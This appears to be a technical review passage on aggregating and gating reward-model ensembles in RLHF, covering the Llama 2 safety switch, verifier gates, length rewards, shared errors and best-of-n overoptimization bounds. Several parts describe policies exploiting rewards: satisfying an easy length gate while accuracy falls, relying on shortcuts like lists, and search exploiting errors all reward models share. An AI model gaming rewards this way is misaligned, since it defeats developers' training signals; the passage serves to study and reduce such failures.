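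These rewards measured different goals, so they provide no direct evidence about an ensemble whose members all estimate the same quality. For that kind of ensemble, the argument for standardizing each member's scores separately is still based on arithmetic.

### Switching between rewards

A gate can also decide which reward a response receives. The Llama 2 developers trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety because the two goals often conflict. Their combined reward is

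- the safety score, if the developers had tagged the prompt as likely to elicit unsafe answers or if the safety score is below 0.15
- the helpfulness score otherwise.

Both scores lie between 0 and 1. The pipeline converts the chosen score p to log(p/(1 − p)) and standardizes the result before PPO uses it.

On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the responses below the threshold were unsafe, but only 55% of all unsafe responses fell below it. If training produced a similar mix, the policy would have received the helpfulness score for nearly half of its unsafe responses to untagged prompts.

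The switch creates a jump in the reward. A response with a helpfulness score of 0.9, which converts to a reward of 2.20, drops to −1.82 if its safety score falls from 0.16 to 0.14, as the developers intended. But for a response with a helpfulness score of 0.05, the same fall in safety raises the reward from −2.94 to −1.82, so an unhelpful response can gain by becoming less safe. This follows from the formula, which doesn't show how often it affected training.

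With an ensemble of safety models, the aggregation rule would determine whether the policy receives the helpfulness score or the safety score. Suppose eight members score a response at 0.5 and two score it at 0.02. The policy would receive the helpfulness score if the rule takes the mean, which is 0.40, but the safety score if it takes the minimum, which is 0.02.

Other pipelines pay one reward only if the response earns another. Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to solve math problems in at most 4,000 tokens, which are the units of text that a model processes. The length limit was much easier to satisfy than correctness. Cutting the weight of the length reward to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often responses exceeded the limit. Paying it only for correct answers had a clear effect on AIME:

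| Method | Length reward | Accuracy | Over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | For any short answer | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GRPO | For correct short answers only | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO | For any short answer | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GDPO | For correct short answers only | 57.7% | 12.3% |

The condition made the policy give priority to correctness, at the price of more long answers.

### Using a verifier as the gate

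For math problems, a program called a verifier can check the final answer. Its judgments are more reliable than a reward model's, but they carry no information when every response in a group fails, which is common on hard problems. If a policy solves a problem 5% of the time, eight attempts have a 66% chance of all failing. Agrawal and colleagues found that a 1.5-billion-parameter model failed every attempt on 45.6% of the prompts in one math dataset and 82.9% in a harder one.

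Their method, VeriGate, uses the verifier alone whenever a group contains both correct and incorrect answers. If every answer is wrong, it switches to a process reward model's scores for the individual steps. Each step receives the sum of its own score and the scores of all later steps, and the method standardizes these sums within the group. Agrawal and colleagues report that average accuracy improved by about 20% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 12% for a 7-billion-parameter model.

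Summing the step scores could favor longer solutions. If every step scores 0.8, the first step of a ten-step solution gets 8, while the first step of a five-step solution gets 4. The proof about shared shifts doesn't rule this out, because splitting one solution into more steps raises only that solution's scores.

Tao and colleagues instead always use the reward model but limit its range. Responses that fail the verifier receive a score near 0, and those that pass receive one near 1. The reward model ranks responses within each band. If each band extends 0.05 to either side, the best failed response scores 0.05 and the worst passing response scores 0.95, so the reward model can never rank a failed response above a passing one.

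| Reward used in training | Easily checked problems | Hard-to-check problems |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 56.4% | 54.6% |
| Verifier only | 58.3% | 57.1% |
| Reward model within the verifier's bands | 62.0% | 66.3% |

These results come from a 4-billion-parameter model trained on easily checked problems. With a weaker starting model, the gains were smaller, and the combined reward did worse than either of the other rewards on one benchmark.

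The width of the bands limits the reward model's influence only in groups that contain both passing and failing responses. If all the responses fail, their scores lie between −0.05 and 0.05, and dividing by the group's standard deviation makes the differences between them as large as those in a mixed group. The reward model's scores then determine the whole update, much as the process reward model's scores do in VeriGate.

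### What a policy learns from a hard threshold

Suppose the reward is 1 for any response whose score passes a threshold and 0 for any other. The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty implies that training multiplies the probability of every passing response by the same factor, whether the response barely passes or passes easily.

If high scores were rare to begin with, most passing responses will score close to the threshold. For example, if the starting policy's scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the threshold is 2, then 73% of the passing responses score between 2 and 2.5. Small scoring errors matter most in this range, because they can decide whether a response passes.

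The length experiments give partial evidence. Under both GRPO and GDPO, the policy earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 training steps, while its accuracy fell. A policy can therefore learn to satisfy an easy gate quickly. Liu and colleagues tracked the reward and the longest response in each batch, so their data cannot show whether response lengths clustered just below 4,000 tokens.

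When the gate counts votes, training gives the policy no incentive to get passing scores from more members than the rule requires, however low the other scores are. Training could therefore produce more responses like A, with passing scores from a majority of members and very low scores from a minority. A veto at −1 instead creates an incentive to raise the lowest scores, but only until they reach −1.

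### Soft gates

A soft gate changes the reward gradually. *Grounding the Score* (2026) uses one to judge reasoning about images. It estimates how reliably the image supports the claims in a step, on a scale from 0 to 1, and multiplies the step's reward by

σ(10 · (reliability − 0.5)).

The gate factor is 0.12 when reliability is 0.3, 0.5 when it is 0.5, and 0.88 when it is 0.7. The method applies the gate only when scoring solutions, not when training the model that scores them. The method's accuracy changed little when the gate's midpoint moved between 0.4 and 0.6.

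*Residual Advantage* (2026) combines a hard gate on correctness with a soft gate on length. Wrong answers earn 0, while correct answers earn 1 up to 8,000 tokens, after which the reward falls linearly to 0 at 12,000 tokens.

Standardization can make such a gate hard again. If seven responses in a group of eight earn 1 and the last earns less, the last gets an advantage of −2.47 whether its reward is 0.9, 0.5 or 0. A correct answer that runs 400 tokens over the limit therefore receives the same negative update as a wrong answer.

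A soft gate can also work across several rewards. *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (2025) identifies two problems with adding rewards directly: several good scores can hide one that is dangerously low, and the policy gains as much from improving a score that is already high as from fixing a bad one. It proposes transforming each reward before adding them all together.

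Wang, Nagpal and colleagues' 2024 work on combining rewards derives one such transformation from probability. Wang and colleagues call a response good on some property if a rater would prefer it to a reference response. They then add the logarithms of these probabilities:

u = Σ log σ(rᵢ − rᵢ,ref).

If the judgments on different properties are independent for a given response, u is the logarithm of the probability that the response is good on all of them. The sum works like a soft "and".

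For example, suppose one response has a 90% chance of being good on each of two properties, and another has a 45% chance on one and a 99% chance on the other. Adding the raw scores gives both responses 4.39, so training would not favor either. The chance of being good on both properties is 81% for the first response and 45% for the second. At a KL weight of 1, the transformed reward therefore favors the balanced response by a factor of 1.8.

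Wang and colleagues tested this with rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness, using both best-of-n with up to 191 responses and PPO. They counted how often a response beat the starting policy's median on both properties. The sum of transformed rewards did better than the best weighted sum of raw rewards in both settings. It also helped when the policy had moved only slightly from its starting point, where overoptimization was unlikely, so they attribute that part of the gain to the "and" effect. When they applied the transformation to single rewards, the policies relied less on shortcuts such as writing lists or telling users to consult a professional.

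The reference has to suit the prompt. Using zero as the reference for every prompt gave worse results than using the raw reward. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to the arbitrary offsets in the rewards. A filter with a threshold of zero can fail for the same reason.

For an ensemble, a developer could average the transformed scores of the members:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
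| Average log-sigmoid score | −0.91 | −0.73 | −0.91 | −0.47 |
| Standardized as one group | −0.84 | +0.14 | −0.88 | +1.58 |

No response can pass a threshold of zero under this rule, because the logarithm of a probability is never positive. A response that every member scores the same as the reference gets −0.69, and only D scores higher.

Averaging makes more sense than adding here because the members all estimate the same quality, so their estimates are not independent. Each member gives D a 62% chance of beating the reference, but treating ten such estimates as independent would give D less than a 1% chance of being good.

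### Filters that remove contested data

A developer might also drop every response whose scores have a high variance across the ensemble, expecting to remove mistakes. With a variance limit of 1, this filter keeps D and drops A, B and C, whether their scores cluster because of a hidden defect, an unusual strength or a difference in taste.

Disagreement among human raters suggests how much data such a filter might remove. In the MultiPref comparisons that Wang, He and colleagues analyzed, raters took opposite sides on 42.77% of pairs when judging helpfulness, but agreed completely on about 87% when judging harmlessness. Dropping every pair with opposing ratings would therefore remove about 43% of the helpfulness judgments but at most 13% of the harmlessness judgments, giving harmlessness more weight in the remaining data.

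This estimate is calculated from human disagreement, not measured by filtering with an ensemble's variance. The actual losses could be smaller, because reward models trained on pooled comparisons can agree on a response that divides people. If the models do reproduce the raters' disagreements, the policy will get the least training on the questions where people's preferences differ most.

Some pipelines instead filter on the variance across responses to the same prompt. *AgentV-RL* (2026), which trains a model to verify answers, drops a group when all its responses earn the same reward, since such a group is too easy or too hard for the model to learn anything from. With an ensemble, the aggregation rule would influence which groups are kept. If a group contained only A, B and C, the mean and the variance penalty would each give all three the same score, and the filter would drop the prompt.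 Under the entropic score, the three scores would differ, so the filter would keep the prompt and training would reinforce B and make A less likely.

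## Which errors can no aggregation rule remove?

If all ten reward models in an ensemble overrate a response by 3 points, their scores agree, so no aggregation rule can detect the mistake. This kind of error probably caused the overlong summaries in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments.

### Shared and differing errors

Afrin and Shihab separate the errors that all members share from the errors on which they differ. Leaving aside any remaining scale offsets, member j's score for a response is

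true quality + c + uⱼ.

The shared error c varies from response to response but is the same for every member, while uⱼ belongs to member j alone. Suppose that these errors average zero and are independent of one another. With J members,

variance of the average score's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

expected disagreement = ((J − 1)/J) · Var(u),

where disagreement is the variance of the members' scores for one response. Adding members shrinks the differing errors in the average but leaves the shared error as it was. Disagreement doesn't depend on c at all, because adding the same number to every score doesn't change their spread.

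Low disagreement can therefore accompany a very unreliable average. In this example, ten members each have a total error variance of 1:

| Part of the variance that is shared | Variance of the average's error | Expected disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 90% | 0.91 | 0.09 |

A developer who picked the ensemble with the least disagreement would get the one with the least accurate average.

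### How many independent members an ensemble is worth

If ρ is the average correlation between two members' errors, and all members have the same error variance, the effective ensemble size is

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ).

An ensemble's effective size is the number of independent members whose average would be equally accurate. If the members' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the effective size is 1.8 with ten members and 1.95 with forty, and it never exceeds two. Reducing the correlation helps much more than adding members. With a correlation of 0.2, ten members have an effective size of 3.6.

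Ensembles of language models acting as judges have had low effective sizes in recent measurements. These judges vote instead of giving reward scores, but the same formula applies to their errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) made ten judges from five open-weight models by giving each model two different prompts. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.21 on 1,133 comparisons, so the ten were worth about 3.5 independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.391 for nine judges, which makes them worth 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, or 5.1% of the test, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

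More accurate judges can share more of their remaining errors. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91 to 93% of 400 comparisons, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.41 independent judges. Using different providers didn't help much, as the average correlation was 0.42 between frontier models from different providers and 0.40 between three Gemini models.

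Effective size measures how redundant the judges are, not how accurate they are. Adding five open-weight judges to six frontier judges raised the effective size from 1.88 to 3.83 and the accuracy of the majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%. But a majority vote of only GPT, Claude and Grok was more accurate, at 93.3%.

The average correlation also does not show which members share an error. If the eight members that gave response A a +2 share a mistake, the minimum and the entropic score can still respond to it, because the other two scored the response differently. Hossain and colleagues found that when errors were concentrated in a subgroup of judges, the average correlation could fall even as majority decisions became less reliable.

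Two methods were tested for ranking decisions by reliability, so that a pipeline could keep only the best-supported ones. One discounts agreement between judges whose errors usually coincide. The other counts only supporting judges outside a subgroup known to be vulnerable. Neither worked best for both patterns of error, so a small set of trusted answers was used to choose a method for each dataset. On eight outside datasets about factual accuracy, this procedure chose the plain majority vote every time.

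### Why the scores cannot reveal a shared error

Afrin and Shihab prove that the members' scores alone cannot identify an error that all members share.

Let q be a response's true quality, bⱼ member j's offset for the prompt, and eⱼ that member's whole error on the response. Take any function h of the prompt and response that averages zero over the candidate responses to each prompt. Now suppose that true quality is q + h instead of q, and that every member's error is eⱼ − h instead of eⱼ. The scores are

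(q + h) + bⱼ + (eⱼ − h) = q + bⱼ + eⱼ,

exactly as before. The differences between members' errors are also unchanged, since h cancels, but the error of their average has changed by h. The two situations produce identical scores, so no calculation on those scores can tell them apart.

For example, all ten members score response D at +0.5. It could be half a point better than the reference answer, or it could be 2.5 points worse, with every member overrating it by 3 points. In the second case, if responses like D make up 10% of the candidates, h still averages zero as long as the other responses are a third of a point better than in the first case and the members underrate them by that much more.

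Every rule that returns a unanimous score unchanged gives D a score of 0.5 in both situations, whether the rule uses the variance or the clusters and whatever the values of λ and β. Keeping all ten scores until a later step doesn't help either, and a gate that sends contested responses to a person would let D through.

Penalizing disagreement could still limit the damage from shared errors if the large ones tend to occur on unfamiliar text, where the members also disagree more. But to know whether this happens, a developer needs evidence from outside the ensemble or an assumption about how errors arise. CARE, which Afrin and Shihab tested, makes such an assumption by modeling quality and shared influences as separate hidden causes of the scores.

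### How far selection can exploit the remaining error

An error that survives averaging does more damage when a system searches for high scores. Suppose best-of-n selects the response with the highest average score. Afrin and Shihab show that this score exceeds the response's true quality, on average, by at most

b̄ + √(2v · log n),

where b̄ is the members' average offset for the prompt and v is the variance of the average score's error. (The paper writes K for the number of candidates, n.)

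The proof starts from the fact that the selected response's error cannot exceed the largest error among the candidates. If z₁, …, zₙ are the candidates' errors, then for any t > 0

average of max zₖ ≤ (1/t) · log(Σ average of exp(t·zₖ)) ≤ (log n)/t + t·v/2.

The first step holds because the exponential of the largest error is no greater than the sum of all the exponentials. The second step uses an assumption about the errors' tails. Choosing t = √(2 log n / v) minimizes the right side and gives the square-root term.

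The table applies this to 64 candidates, with each member's errors normally distributed with a variance of 1. The last column gives the average overstatement, ignoring offsets, if the candidates' true quality is also normally distributed with a variance of 1.

| Ensemble | v | √(2v · log 64) | Average overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| One member | 1.00 | 2.88 | 1.66 |
| Ten members, correlation 0.5 | 0.55 | 2.14 | 1.04 |
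| Unlimited members, correlation 0.5 | 0.50 | 2.04 | 0.96 |
| Ten members, correlation 0 | 0.10 | 0.91 | 0.22 |

With a correlation of 0.5, expanding the ensemble from ten members to an unlimited number barely helps. The actual overstatement is well below the bound because the system often picks a response partly for its real quality. The bound rises slowly with more searching. Squaring the number of candidates, from 64 to 4,096, increases the square-root term by 41%.

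A second bound limits the average quality lost by not choosing the best candidate to at most 2√(2v · log n), or 4.3 points for ten members with a correlation of 0.5. The offset b̄ cancels, as it does in any choice between responses to the same prompt.

The theorem assumes that the errors are sub-Gaussian, meaning that their tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance v. Measuring the variance does not establish this, and rare, very large errors could break the bound. The candidates' errors don't have to be independent. If the search reacts to earlier scores, the errors must still average zero and have light tails given everything that came before. Policy training can violate that condition by moving toward text that the members overrate.

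The theorem also applies only to averages with fixed weights. It does not cover the minimum, the variance penalty or the entropic score, because each member's influence on those results depends on the scores.

### Measuring the shared error with two anchors

To estimate the shared error, a developer needs an outside measure of quality, which Afrin and Shihab call an anchor. Subtracting the anchor from each member's score gives an estimate of that member's error. But the anchor has errors too, and subtracting it adds the same mistake to every member's estimated error, which makes noise in the anchor indistinguishable from an error the members share.

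A developer can estimate the variance of the error in the ensemble's average score by using two anchors, which are separate noisy measures of each response's true quality. Subtracting each anchor from the average score gives two estimates of the error on every response, and the developer calculates the covariance between them across responses to the same prompt. If the anchors' errors are independent of each other and of the members' errors, the anchor noise cancels and the covariance equals the error variance. In a simulation with a true error variance of 0.625 and an anchor noise variance of 1, a single anchor gave an estimate of 1.626, while two anchors gave 0.623.

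Independent anchors are hard to obtain. If both anchors share an error with all the members, subtracting either anchor removes that error from the estimate, so the method misses it. Two reward models from different companies could easily fail in this way. A program that checks answers and a reward model kept out of the ensemble would be a more credible pair.

Anchors can also disagree badly. Afrin and Shihab compared two anchors, a reward model built on Llama and one built on Mistral. The anchors' rankings had a correlation of 0.42 on GSM8K math problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where no program can check which anchor is right. The estimated loss from choosing the wrong response to an open-ended prompt was 4.0 under one anchor and 7.3 under the other.

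Another theorem extends the two-anchor method to any aggregation rule fixed in advance, including the minimum. It requires scores with a known range and removes the offsets by comparing two responses per prompt. On GSM8K, the anchors were an exact check of the answer and a Llama reward model. With 80 pairs of responses, the typical estimate of the error variance was 0.017, but the allowance for sampling error was about 0.61. All 855 resulting guarantees were too loose to be useful. Reducing the allowance to the size of the estimate would take about 100,000 pairs.

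### Audits on real reward models

Afrin and Shihab tested five reward models from three families, built on DeBERTa, Gemma and Mistral. They measured quality with a separate Llama reward model and generated the responses with two small language models. An ensemble of four of the tested models was equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones.

| Best of 32 responses | One reward model | Four reward models |
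|---|---|---|
| Overstatement, SmolLM2 responses | 1.19 | 0.80 |
| Overstatement, Qwen responses | 1.27 | 0.69 |
| Loss against the best candidate, SmolLM2 | 1.80 | 1.62 |
| Loss against the best candidate, Qwen | 1.72 | 1.45 |

The larger ensemble reduced the overstatement more than it improved the choice of response. This audit used one anchor, the Llama model, so noise in that model could make the effective size look too small. Errors that the Llama model shares with the ensemble would make the effective size look too large.

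Another audit compared aggregation rules on 120 GSM8K problems, with 32 candidate answers per problem and an exact check of correctness. The counts below come from the reported success rates. Every row combines all five reward models, except the row for the best single model.

| Rule | Correct answers chosen |
|---|---|
| Best single reward model | 9 |
| CARE | 11 |
| Mean | 12 |
| Minimum | 13 |
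| Mean minus a disagreement penalty | 13 |
| Weights chosen to minimize error variance | 13 |

A perfect selector would have found 44 correct answers, so every rule missed at least 31 of them. The mean and the three highest-scoring rules differed by one answer, which is far too little to show that one is better than another. Using the mean of all five reward models raised the success rate slightly, by 2.8 percentage points over the average single model (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8).

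This is consistent with the reward models sharing most of their errors, but it's a narrow test. The small language model that wrote the answers was right only 3% of the time, and these reward models may just be bad at scoring math.

### How well disagreement predicts error

If the models' errors were normally distributed with the same variance on every response, their disagreement on a particular response would not help predict the error in their average, because the spread of a normal sample is independent of its mean. Disagreement can still be useful in practice because some responses are harder to judge than others, and this difficulty can increase both the errors the models share and the errors that differ between them.

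An early test found only a weak link between an ensemble's variance and its error. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, trained ensembles to judge summaries, using labels from a reward model trained on a larger set of human comparisons. Because they knew the labeling model's exact probabilities, they could measure each ensemble's error directly. The rank correlation between variance and error was 0.25 with three members and at most 0.36 with 42, which explains only about 13% of the variation.

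Gleave and Irving also used disagreement between ensemble members to choose which human comparisons to train on. After 4,096 comparisons, this worked no better than choosing at random. Christiano and colleagues had found a similar method useful in about three quarters of their simulated robot tasks and Atari games. Gleave and Irving suspect that their ensemble members were too alike because they all started from the same pretrained model. Such members would share much of their error, but Gleave and Irving did not test this explanation by pretraining several models separately.

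In *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026) found a more useful but still moderate link between an ensemble's variance and its accuracy. Their ensemble had five preference models, each trained on a different set of prompts to estimate the probability that the first of two responses is better. A language model supplied the correct labels. On 37,614 new comparisons, the ensemble was right 92.0% of the time in the tenth with the lowest variance and 59.4% in the tenth with the highest.

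A randomly chosen mistake had a higher variance than a randomly chosen correct prediction 67% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Checking the 10% of predictions with the highest variance would have found only about 17% of the mistakes. Some of the link between variance and mistakes may come from near-ties, where small differences between ensemble members can change the predicted probabilities a lot and mistakes are common anyway.

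Formenti and colleagues then trained two policies against each other. One wrote a response, and the other wrote an alternative that would make the ensemble disagree as much as possible about which was better. The first policy learned to write responses that made this difficult. After training, the ensemble's members disagreed more, with average variance rising from 0.0051 to 0.0139, but the ensemble was wrong less often overall. Its error rate was 34.3% on comparisons from the untrained policies and 19.4% on those from the trained policies.

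Disagreement among the reward models still helped to locate the ensemble's errors on the trained policies' comparisons. One tenth of the untrained policies' comparisons had a variance above the chosen threshold. Among the trained policies' comparisons above that same threshold, the ensemble was wrong on 29.7%. These comparisons contained 49.2% of all the mistakes, so reviewing only them would have missed slightly more than half.

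Disagreement among reward models may predict errors in comparisons better than errors in individual scores. *Wrong Together* (2026) studied language models that simulate survey respondents and found that 58% of the error variance was shared across models. Disagreement predicted errors in the differences between estimates better than errors in the estimates themselves, with an AUC 0.16 higher (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Subtracting one estimate from another cancels any error common to both. For reward models, the harmful shared errors are those that differ between responses to the same prompt, because subtraction doesn't cancel them and they can change which response wins.

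Larger models may not automatically give better uncertainty estimates. *RewardUQ* found diminishing returns as model size increased, which it attributes to greater overconfidence in larger models. When a test's reference labels come from a learned model, the test counts any mistake that model shares with the ensemble as a correct prediction.
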